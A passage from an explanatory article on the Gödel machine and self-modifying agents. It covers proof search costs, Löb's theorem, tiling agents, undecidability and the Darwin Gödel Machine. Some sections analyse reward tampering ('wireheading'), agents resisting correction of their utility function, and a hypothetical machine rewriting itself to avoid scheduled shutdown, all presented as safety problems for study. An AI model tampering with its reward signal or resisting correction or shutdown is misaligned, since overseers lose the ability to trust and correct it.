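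Another possible objection is based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a given non-trivial question about what that program computes. Schmidhuber replied that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. This answers the claim that useful proofs are impossible in general, but it does not show that any particular proof is short enough to find. He also argued that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, people cannot do much either. But programmers regularly improve software without proofs, by trying changes and keeping those that work.

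### Improvement by the machine's own measure

Even with true axioms and a good searcher, the theorem guarantees improvement only as measured by the utility function. Schmidhuber described environments in which a machine maximises its reward by "becoming dumb". If the task is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. This increases its utility, although it can no longer learn or solve any other problem.

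*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) examines similar choices. Its agents are variants of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing time, and can modify their own code. The environment can read this code but not change it. Orseau and Ring compared agents that maximise reward, pursue a goal, predict their inputs or seek knowledge, and considered whether each would modify itself to its own detriment.

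They tested this with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's entry on it, the agent is offered more reward than it could get any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to take any action except some default. A utility maximiser accepts. But if it is mistaken about the offer, it receives very little and can no longer do anything about it. A Gödel machine that deletes its software because of a false axiom about a lever would be in the same position.

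A companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by Ring and Orseau (2011), gave four kinds of agents a "delusion box" that could change their inputs, and let the environment rewrite their code. Under reasonable circumstances, the reward-maximising agent behaved exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. This matters for a Gödel machine whose reward arrives as input bits because, although its rewrites cannot overwrite the input directly, its outputs may affect the device that supplies it. Unless the axioms or the utility function distinguish earned rewards from manipulated ones, a rewrite may provably raise utility by manipulating rewards.

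Even a change in the scale of the rewards can alter what counts as an improvement. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that such a change can turn an AIXI agent from suicidal to determined to preserve itself. The same can happen with a Gödel machine that maximises the sum of its rewards and can affect the length of its life. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, an extra step never lowers the sum, but if 1 is subtracted from every reward, an extra step never raises it.

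A change that improves the machine by its own measure can also damage its ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analysed agents that learn from limited data and change themselves only after proving that the change immediately raises their utility. In their example, an agent classifies points on a line using polynomials, and may raise the degree by one whenever this raises its utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any assignment of two labels to 20 different points, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent will classify new points correctly. Without a cap on the degree, changes that each raise utility can make a learnable task unlearnable. The Gödel machine considers its whole future instead of the immediate gain, so it faces this problem only if its utility function or axioms overvalue the fit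 to known data.

### When a rational agent keeps its utility function

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps pursuing them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Whether the agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its future.

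| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it assumes it will follow | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future one | Prefers a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will actually have | Makes only changes that keep its actions optimal |

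In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic agent makes this change because it judges the future by the new function. Its total utility is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight future utility gets. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, the highest possible value, however badly the agent plays.

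A realistic agent instead values an action as

E[ present utility + γ · value of the future under the policy that the action installs ]

and uses its present utility function for both terms. After the change, its future self would play worse chess, so it leaves the function alone. The general proof works in the same way. If a new policy would act worse than the present one after some possible input, installing it would lower the expected value, and an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves in essentially the same way.

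Like the realistic evaluation, the Gödel machine's target theorem uses the present utility function to assess the new program's actual behaviour. But the result of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows how its actions will modify it. A Gödel machine may start with a poor problem solver and rely on proofs to improve it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) reports that the result does not hold for agents with bounded rationality.

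Keeping the utility function also does not protect its input. The realistic chess agent could leave its function unchanged and alter the chess program to report wins. Such interference with the reward signal is a form of wireheading, a term borrowed from direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, considered wireheading an unsolved problem for rational self-improving systems above a certain capability, although many others expected such systems to avoid it.

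### Keeping a goal and being safe for people

Reliably keeping its utility function can make an agent dangerous. If the designers specified the wrong function and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction makes the future worse as measured by its current function. Everitt and colleagues also noted that an agent designed to learn its values over time may modify itself to stop learning them, and that an agent may stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected utility.

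The same reasoning applies to a Gödel machine. Suppose its utility is the number of parcels it delivers, and its axioms correctly imply that people will switch it off tomorrow for maintenance. A rewrite that keeps it running may let it deliver more parcels, so the target theorem may be true. Any danger the rewrite poses to people affects the theorem only if the utility function counts that danger.

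### What the proof requirement promises

With the original target theorem, the proof requirement gives the following guarantees, which agents that only test their changes lack:

1. **A rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting**, provided that the target theorem is true and the machine carries out the switch as its axioms describe. True axioms and observations, together with valid inferences, are enough to make the theorem true.
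2. **The machine does not give up a more valuable future for an immediate gain**, provided that the old software would have found and installed the better alternative in time. Programs that the searcher would never find do not count.
3. **A rewrite is useful on balance even after its effects on later rewrites**, provided that the proof correctly describes how the new software will change itself. Individual later rewrites may still do harm.
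4. **The machine replaces its utility function only if the present function favours doing so**, provided that the axioms correctly predict how the machine will behave afterwards. This does not guarantee that the function stays the same or that its input remains honest.
5. **The machine can adopt any rewrite for which it completes a proof**, provided that enough time remains to prepare the switch. It may never find such a proof, and some useful rewrites have none.
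6. **A rewrite benefits people only to the extent that higher utility means a better outcome for them.** The proof requirement does not ensure this. It depends on whether the designers chose a utility function that includes people's interests.

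## Why a proof-based agent has trouble trusting its successor

When a Gödel machine installs a new proof searcher, that searcher determines its later rewrites. To prove the target theorem for this switch, the machine must show that those rewrites will be good before their proofs exist. It therefore needs a basis for concluding that whatever the new searcher proves is true. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows that an axiom system can prove little about the truth of its own theorems.

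### Löb's theorem

Let A be an axiom system that includes ordinary arithmetic. A ⊢ φ means that A proves the statement φ. Since numbers can encode formulas and proofs, A can also express statements about its own proofs, such as □φ, which means that a proof of φ exists in A.

If A is sound, then □φ → φ (if φ has a proof in A, φ is true) holds for every φ. Löb's theorem concerns the cases in which A can prove this:

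If A ⊢ □φ → φ, then A ⊢ φ.

In words, A can prove "if φ has a proof, φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose that A proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "not φ" to A as a new axiom, and call the enlarged system B. Since B proves both □φ → φ and "not φ", it also proves that A has no proof of φ.
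3. A proves φ exactly when adding "not φ" to A produces a contradiction. To say that A has no proof of φ is therefore to say that B is consistent, so B proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, B is inconsistent.
5. Adding "not φ" to A thus produces a contradiction, which means that A proves φ.

### From the theorem to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. They called them tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. The most straightforward way to build such an agent from formal logic runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

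A hypothetical boiler controller performs an action only after proving in the formal system A that the action is safe. An engineer offers it a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but searches for proofs faster. The controller may install the successor only if it can prove that installing it is safe.

1. By reading the successor's code, the controller proves that the successor takes an action a only if it has a proof that a is safe: takes(a) → □safe(a).
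2. To approve the successor, the controller needs takes(a) → safe(a) for every action a.
3. The missing link is □safe(a) → safe(a).
4. By Löb's theorem, A proves this link for an action only if A also proves that the action is safe.
5. If A proved the link for every action, it would prove every action safe, including closing all the valves at full pressure. A sound system cannot prove that, so the controller cannot approve the successor in this way.

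The controller cannot even exclude actions it has proved dangerous. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that closing all the valves is safe. If the controller could prove that no such proof exists, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The controller could do without the general link by working out and checking each of the successor's actions in advance. But it would then have to do the successor's work itself, and a successor is most useful where its predecessor cannot do the work. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the term "Vingean principle", taken from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, for the requirement that a theory of trust between agents allow for cases in which one agent cannot predict what the other will do.

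### What goes wrong with too much self-trust

Fallenstein and Soares worked out the obstacle in a model that resembles a Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and falls back on the default if the check fails. To approve an action that installs a successor of the same design, it must prove that:

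- the action does install this successor, so that its expected utility depends on what the successor does next;
- the successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own default;
- whatever the successor chooses in place of its default is at least as good as that default.

The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof, so the last condition again requires inferring that a statement is true from the fact that the successor proved it.

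A designer can't safely add that step to the axioms, because by Löb's theorem, an axiom system that assumes its own theorems are true proves every statement. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step.

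The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is as good as pressing. It therefore waits, and since the same reasoning applies at every later step, it never presses the button.

This reasoning requires only that the agent trust its future conclusions enough to act on them now, whatever the details of its formal logic. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, lacks that trust, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. The same lack of trust prevents it from making good rewrites, and any way around that obstacle must also keep the agent from delaying forever.

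### The obstacle in a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares applied their result to a Gödel machine that rewrites itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms. The first machine cannot prove those axioms consistent, so it cannot rule out that the second will prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber had written years earlier, in his list of frequently asked questions, that the proof for the first rewrite means the danger of destructive later ones is "fully taken care of". His claim applies once the machine has proved a true target theorem. The Löbian obstacle concerns whether the machine can prove such a theorem when the new software will also act on proofs. The two are compatible, because the Global Optimality Theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof.

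Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher shows where the machine needs to trust its successor. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. The old searcher would find and install a new program after 200 steps, and the faster searcher would install the same program after 100.

| The program that both searchers find | Total reward with the old searcher | Total reward with the faster searcher |
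|---|---|---|
| Earns 3 per step | 200 + 800 × 3 = 2,600 | 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 |
| Earns nothing | 200 | 100 |

The faster searcher is worth installing only if the program it finds is good. The searcher will have proved a target theorem about that program, but to conclude that the program is good, the machine must infer that the theorem is true because the searcher proved it. Löb's theorem blocks this inference as a general principle. Even a small improvement to the searcher can therefore be hard to justify, although it seems obviously useful to people who assume the axioms are sound.

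Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem with the other side of the target theorem, the value of continuing to search. If the axioms were inconsistent, the old searcher could prove any rewrite useful, and it might happen to pick the best one. The machine cannot rule this out, so they concluded that it cannot prove any rewrite strictly better than waiting.

That conclusion is too strong for a machine if delay reduces its reward. In the earlier lever example, an upper limit on the reward from waiting is enough to decide the comparison, without any assumption about what the searcher will prove.

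### Which rewrites escape it

A rewrite avoids the obstacle if the machine can compare the outcomes without assuming that future proofs are correct. This is possible in several cases:

- **The new program does not act on proofs.** A loop that presses a lever is an example, since the machine can derive its behaviour directly from the code. The machine may lose its ability to make further proved improvements.
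- **The new program faces only a few possible situations.** The machine can then check its response to each of them in advance.
- **The same later rewrites follow at the same times whether or not the machine switches.** Suppose a better problem solver earns 200 units instead of 100 before the next rewrite, and the reward after that is X in either case. Then 200 + X is greater than 100 + X, whatever X may be.

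The last case could also cover a faster proof searcher, if it delivered its results at the same moments as the old one and gave the saved time to the problem solver. But the machine would have to prove that later rewrites would be the same. They may differ, because the proof searcher compares each new candidate with the software currently running, and a better problem solver is harder to improve on.

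### Successors with weaker axioms

An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of axiom systems that starts with A₀ = ZFC. Each later system Aₙ₊₁ adds to Aₙ the assumption that whatever Aₙ proves is true. An agent that uses A₇ can approve a successor that uses A₆, because Löb's theorem does not apply when the agent trusts a system other than its own.

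However, each generation uses up one level. After seven rewrites the agent has reached A₀ and can no longer justify a successor by this argument. A designer can start at a higher level, but the number of levels is fixed in advance. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, even an agent that leaves its code unchanged counts as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

They also report a result by Fallenstein in which the levels do not run out. There is an infinite sequence of sound axiom systems, each of which proves that the next one is right about statements of the form "for every number n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check ψ(n) for any given n. An example is "for every n, the boiler does not explode in its first n steps", if a computer can predict the boiler's behaviour.

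Comparing the total rewards of two actions over an unlimited future does not have this form at first sight. Fallenstein and Soares restated it for rewards between 0 and 1, where the weight given to later rewards shrinks fast enough for all the weights to have a finite sum. A new action is at least as good as the default if, for all numbers m and n:

(weighted reward from the new action up to step m) + (all the weight after step m) ≥ (weighted reward from the default up to step n)

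The middle term is the most that the new action could still yield after step m. A computer can check the inequality for each m and n if the rewards and weights are computable. The agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but only for goals that fit this form.

### Parametric trust

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation keep the same axioms. The axioms contain a symbol K, which stands for an unspecified whole number. They allow a weakened step from proof to truth. If K is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about K, the same statement holds for K − 1.

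Suppose the boiler controller takes an action only if it proves that the boiler will stay safe for the next K steps. Its successor follows the same rule one step later. From the successor's proof, the controller may infer only that the boiler will be safe for K − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The controller can check its own step directly, so it can prove safety for all K steps, as its rule requires. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove.

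The system escapes Löb's theorem because it cannot prove that K is greater than 0. Its theorems are still true for any value of K. People who know this can conclude that the boiler will be safe forever, but the controller cannot.

The drawback appears when the goal involves a definite number. If the controller relies on a chain of successors to keep the boiler safe for 100 steps, it can prove only that they will keep it safe if K is at least 100, and it has no proof that K is that large.

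### Proofs of limited length

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but for a single statement φ and a fixed limit n, A can always prove "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true". A can check every string of at most n symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, A proves φ, and the if-statement follows. If none is, A proves that no such proof exists, and the if-statement is true because its condition is false.

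This matters for a Gödel machine because its life is finite. If it can prove a limit on its remaining time, it can also limit the length of any proof its successor will write. The obstacle is then the amount of computation, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols to check. Shorter arguments exist for some statements of this kind, but they too become longer as the limit rises, so the machine needs a long proof now to trust a successor that will reason for a long time. A single proof covering every limit would amount to □φ → φ again.

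In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suspected that the trouble arises because a proof of fixed length is supposed to establish that proofs of every length are trustworthy. He proposed that an agent should instead prove that a safety proof will exist for each new successor.

In Payor's example, a program either answers whether it would like some chocolate or decides whether to accept another program as its successor. Every program in the chain should take the chocolate. The natural rule is to accept a successor Y if A proves that every chain of successors starting with Y takes the chocolate. A program with this rule cannot accept a copy of itself, for the same reason as the boiler controller. Payor therefore changed the definition of a good program:

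X is good if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, A proves that Y is good.

His program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when A proves that Y is good. For Bot to be good, every Y that A proves good must be a Y that A proves good, which is trivially true. A therefore proves that Bot is good, so Bot accepts a copy of itself. The definition refers to itself only inside a statement about what A proves, so a construction like the self-printing program described earlier makes it legitimate.

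This approach weakens the definition of goodness. The original definition required successors to actually take the chocolate, while this one requires only a proof that they are good. People who trust A can infer from the proof that the successors take the chocolate, but Bot cannot. Bot also rejects some harmless successors, such as a program that accepts Y after proving that a proof of Y's goodness exists. To accept that program, Bot would have to trust A's statements about what A can prove.

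Payor called the method brittle and noted that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. A Gödel machine could not adopt the method without changing its acceptance rule, because the target theorem requires higher utility, not just that a proof will exist in the future.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This removes the obstacle in its original form, but it does not show that such agents will trust their successors. Demski and colleagues looked for results showing that they will. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the response it would have committed to before learning what situation it was in.

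In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues assumed that the environment rewards only outward behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later decisions to trust.

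Another version chooses each response separately, which comes closer to the Vingean principle but can leave the agent unable to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes with probability q that its other choice is red, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green, so it prefers red whenever q exceeds two thirds, even though pressing green twice pays more.

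Demski and colleagues proved that this agent does not prefer to modify itself, but only by assuming such problems away. They called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent's trust comes directly from a belief that its own decisions are good. They then looked for assumptions under which the agent has to reason about its decisions more realistically.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In the discussion of his result, Payor described it as the best approach he knew for giving such probabilities a sound basis. Logical induction has a form of self-trust. If a logical inductor learns that its future version will give a statement a probability of 90 percent, its own probability for the statement approaches 90 percent over time.

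The guarantee holds only in the limit. It allows a finite number of errors, with no bound on when the last one occurs, and a single error may be enough for an agent that rewrites itself to do lasting damage. The method is also far too slow to use.

Using probabilities does not necessarily prevent the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares cite an earlier system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle. That system turned out to allow endless delay in almost the same way as the proof-based systems.

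### A model of self-trust or an engineering problem

Researchers who studied this obstacle did not generally expect future AI systems to decide everything by proof. Fallenstein and Soares called the assumption unrealistic. They started with logic because it suits reasoning about a successor's source code and they expected similar problems in systems that do not use formal proofs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) place self-reference in a broader class of difficulties for agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent has to reason about itself as another physical object, using a model small enough to fit inside the world it describes.

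On this view, proof is a simplified setting for studying when an agent is justified in trusting its future judgement. An exact failure in a simple model gives researchers something to repair, which a general worry about self-modification does not.

Critics object that the obstacle is an artefact of the model. People change their habits and methods without proving that their later judgements will be correct, and learning programs adjust themselves all the time. An agent that accepts a small risk of error does not need to infer φ from □φ, the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

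The objection is right about the theorem, as Armstrong's observation confirms. It is less convincing about the underlying problem, because the procrastination paradox can arise without formal proofs and the positive results for probabilistic agents depend on strong assumptions. All these results concern idealised agents, so it remains an open question how serious the problem is for practical systems.

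For the Gödel machine, though, proof is the actual rule for accepting rewrites, not a simplification of some other rule. A designer can avoid the obstacle by accepting rewrites on weaker evidence, but the machine then loses the guarantee that each rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting.

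## Why no full Gödel machine has been built

The self-modifying agents of the 2020s test their changes because their designers consider proof unworkable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, wrote that proving most changes to be beneficial is "impossible in practice". Their introduction limits the claim to systems about which one makes no restrictive assumptions. They gave the example of adding tools, such as a code search or a program that runs tests, to a coding agent built around a language model. The effect depends on the model's training and on the tasks, even though more tools might seem certain to help. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

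Most edits to working code are useless or harmful, and no sound axiom system can prove that such an edit is beneficial. A machine might also be unable to prove the value of an edit that does help. A proof may exist but take too long to find, a proof may be logically impossible, or nobody may be able to supply the true axioms it would need. Each of these problems would call for a different remedy.

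### The cost of searching for a proof

A Gödel machine's initial searcher tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a very long proof. For example, a loop of a few instructions can check a thousand cases. Schmidhuber called this method bias-optimal proof search and based it on a search algorithm that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

The "bias" is a probability distribution P over proof techniques, which the designer chooses in advance. If a technique w consists of l(w) instructions, and each could be any of K equally likely ones, then

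P(w) = 1/K^l(w)

The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 1/2ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ · P(w) steps, then erases whatever the technique wrote in the scratch space. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so a phase takes about 2ⁱ steps at most.

Suppose a technique has a probability of 1/8 and needs 5 steps to write its proof. It gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4, 4 in phase 5 and 8 in phase 6, where it succeeds. By the end of that phase, the searcher has run at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, not counting the erasing. In general, if a technique w needs f steps, the search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps.

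Schmidhuber proved that if some technique solves a series of problems of increasing difficulty k in f(k) steps, this search solves them in O(f(k)) steps, which is the best possible order of growth. The notation omits the factor 1/P(w) because it does not depend on k, but the factor still multiplies the number of steps the machine has to take.

For a technique of 20 instructions drawn from a set of 64, P(w) is 1/64²⁰, or 2⁻¹²⁰, so the factor 1/P(w) is about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe, for each step of the technique's running time. The search can finish sooner if most of the other candidates crash immediately, but it may still have to start an enormous number of them. A technique of 20 instructions is also short compared with those implied by Schmidhuber's estimate that the constant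 in Levin's search typically far exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to more than 550 instructions from a set of 64.

A better initial bias can greatly reduce this search time. The next table is for the same technique and computer, but with a higher probability for each of the 20 correct instructions in the designer's distribution.

| Probability of each correct instruction | 1/P(w) | Search time per step of the technique | Search time if the technique runs for a million steps |
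|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 42 billion years | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1/16 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days | 38,000 years |
| 1/8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 seconds | 13 days |
| 1/4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |

A designer could get such a distribution from a model trained on existing proofs, which would predict the next instruction much as a language model predicts the next word. The designer could also shorten the technique. If the axioms already include useful theorems, the searcher does not have to derive them, and a technique of 10 instructions may be enough instead of 20. This would reduce 1/P(w) from 2¹²⁰ to 2⁶⁰. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems a designer should add in practice.

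The machine can also learn from its successes if its first rewrite leaves the searcher in place. The searcher stores the technique that found the first target theorem, and later techniques may call it or copy and edit it. Half of the search time then goes to techniques that begin with the most recently stored one, and half to new ones. If the next theorem needs only five more instructions, 1/P(w) for those five is 2³⁰, or about a billion. Schmidhuber put the overhead of this scheme at a factor of about 8. The scheme does not speed up the search for the first target theorem, which may take longer than the machine's lifetime.

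In 2006, Schmidhuber answered the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard. He pointed out that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, relied heavily on automated search, and that people and Gödel machines face the same limits when a proof is hard to find. The comparison is fair, but it does not shorten the search. Better guessing by the searcher can shorten it without any change to the acceptance rule.

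### What undecidability rules out

Suppose someone claims to have a program that decides, for every possible rewrite, whether the rewrite is an improvement. We could use it to find out whether any given program M ever stops:

1. Write a rewrite that first runs M and ignores its output.
2. After M stops, let the rewrite behave like a program that is known to be better than the present one.
3. Ask the deciding program about this rewrite. Leaving aside the delay, the rewrite is an improvement if M stops. If M runs forever, the rewrite never does anything useful.

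Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Jiang Zhang's group applies this reasoning to self-improvement and concludes that any evaluator that always gives an answer will misjudge some rewrites.

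A Gödel machine can leave any number of rewrites undecided, as long as it proves that some of them are useful. Similarly, engineers have proved entire compilers and operating-system kernels correct, even though no algorithm can decide the correctness of every program.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem has similarly limited consequences. It implies that some true statements are unprovable, but not that "this sorting routine is faster and gives the same results" is one of them. The theorem limits a Gödel machine most directly when a rewrite is useful only if the machine's own axioms are consistent, which is the source of the Löbian obstacle.

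Schmidhuber's reply to Rice's theorem, that a limited life contains a limited number of events, is correct but helps little in practice. If a deterministic machine has a million steps left in a fully known environment, it can determine whether a rewrite is useful by simulating both alternatives for a million steps. The question is therefore decidable, but the simulation uses up the steps that the rewrite was supposed to improve. A proof is useful only if it is much shorter than the simulation, as in the earlier example of the lever. For a realistic machine, the limit is usually the length of the proof, and undecidability explains little about why nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

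### A claimed trilemma for safety certificates

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita presents undecidability as a much stronger barrier, arguing that no procedure for certifying the safety of a general AI system can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure certifies only safe systems, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

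The argument covers several kinds of environment:

- **Unlimited inputs.** By Rice's theorem, no procedure can give the right answer for every system.
- **One fixed, finite environment.** Exhaustive search always gives an answer, as Gumbau Mezquita concedes. In the worst case, however, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE, and most of them believe that it includes intractable ones.
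- **Every possible finite environment.** By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no program can even list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

The trilemma limits procedures that must handle every system and every definition of safety. Its result for a fixed environment applies to the worst case and relies on the unproved assumption that PSPACE contains intractable problems. Gumbau Mezquita states both conditions, but he also claims that under this assumption some cases require exponential time. The assumption rules out only tractable procedures in the sense just defined, and many running times lie between tractable and exponential.

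A Gödel machine escapes the trilemma by giving up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita lists a similar design, proof-carrying code, among the possible compromises. In this design, a system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it, and the verifier only checks the proof, which is quick. The system therefore cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. Similarly, a Gödel machine ignores useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful.

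The preprint also applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next self-modification will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system's safety can be certified to last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

That conclusion is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Let a program count as safe if it returns an answer for every input. The rule for modifying a program depends on its answer to input 0. If that answer is 0, the new program never answers anything. If it is any other number, the new program adds 1 to all the old answers. The rule satisfies the theorem's conditions, since it makes some safe programs unsafe and leaves a program that never answers unsafe. But a program that always answers 1 turns into one that always answers 2, then 3, and so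 on. It never stops changing, and we can easily prove that every version is safe.

A Gödel machine reasons about one particular program and one candidate rewrite at a time. The general result that no algorithm works for every program therefore does not settle whether a proof exists for that program.

### Axioms for a language model and its tasks

The example of the new tool points to a difficulty that neither faster search nor stronger logic removes. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of its next 1,000 programming tasks that it will solve, and the candidate rewrite adds a code search tool. In large collections of code, the tool raises the share of solved tasks by 10 percentage points. In small ones, it distracts the model and lowers the share by 5 points. If s is the fraction of future tasks that involve large collections, the overall gain in percentage points is

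10s − 5(1 − s) = 15s − 5

The tool helps if s is greater than one third. Once the machine has this formula and an axiom that s is at least one half, it can prove in a couple of lines that the tool helps. Without any axiom about s, it cannot prove this, because the tool does not help in some environments the axioms allow.

Someone also has to justify the figures of 10 and 5 points, which depend on a trained network. A designer who has the network's weights can describe it exactly, as a long series of multiplications and additions. But the obvious way to derive its response to a given input is to carry out the whole computation, and nobody has a short list of true general statements from which to predict its responses to new tasks, such as using an unfamiliar tool. The designers of many agents don't even have the exact description. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran their Darwin Gödel Machine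 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic has not published.

The tasks are even harder to describe. Useful axioms would have to cover what users will ask for, how their software behaves and what they will accept as a solution. If the designer guesses that s is at least one half, the machine can prove that the tool is useful, but the conclusion is no more reliable than the guess.

Schmidhuber argued that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world if the machine's axioms include the standard axioms of probability. He noted that machine learning research is full of proofs about methods for uncertain environments. Those proofs start from assumptions about where the data come from, for example that all tasks are independent draws from one distribution. The machine can record as theorems that the agent solved 60 of 100 test tasks with the tool and 50 without it, but these theorems are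 only about the past. To conclude anything about future tasks, it needs an axiom that connects them to the test tasks, and that axiom is also an assumption about the world.

A designer could avoid specific claims by using a very general assumption. Schmidhuber's axioms may allow every computable environment, or use his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that take long to compute. The tool's expected utility is then well defined without any knowledge of programming. But the machine would have to weigh all the programs that could be generating its tasks, which makes the proof far harder to find. The result would also depend on whether the prior suits the real world.

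For agents built around a language model, specification is therefore the decisive difficulty. Even a machine that instantly found every proof that exists could not justify the new tool, because the theorem does not follow from any axioms that people can currently write down and have good reason to believe. A machine with true and sufficiently detailed axioms but an ordinary proof searcher might take too long to find the proof, but a better search bias, more useful theorems and faster computers would all help.

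The difficulty is smaller for rewrites that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. Justifying a faster file search that returns the same results requires little information about the tasks beyond whether saving time is useful. The claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract is therefore too broad, although it is reasonable for the kind of change that interested them. The improvements they report include better editing tools, new ways of handling long inputs and a step in which the agent reviews proposed solutions. These all affect what the model reads and does, so their value depends on how the model responds.

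### Attempts at an implementation

In a small simulated world, the designer can write true axioms for everything, so the difficulty of specification does not explain why nobody has completed a Gödel machine for one. The computation needed for proof search and the engineering work matter more there.

In 2011 and 2012, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published papers on implementing the machine, the later one titled *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. In 2013 Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, told MIRI that building an actual implementation was ongoing work and that he was collaborating with MIRI on it.

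In the same interview with MIRI, Steunebrink explained why programming a Gödel machine goes against common practice. Programmers once valued self-modifying code because it saved expensive memory, but they mostly abandoned it as memory became cheap and the code proved prone to errors. Modern programming languages hide a program's internal workings to offer better guarantees of safety and performance, but a Gödel machine needs access to those workings. Steunebrink saw a new opportunity for self-modifying code because automated reasoning was maturing and could let the machine itself work out when, where and how to change its code.

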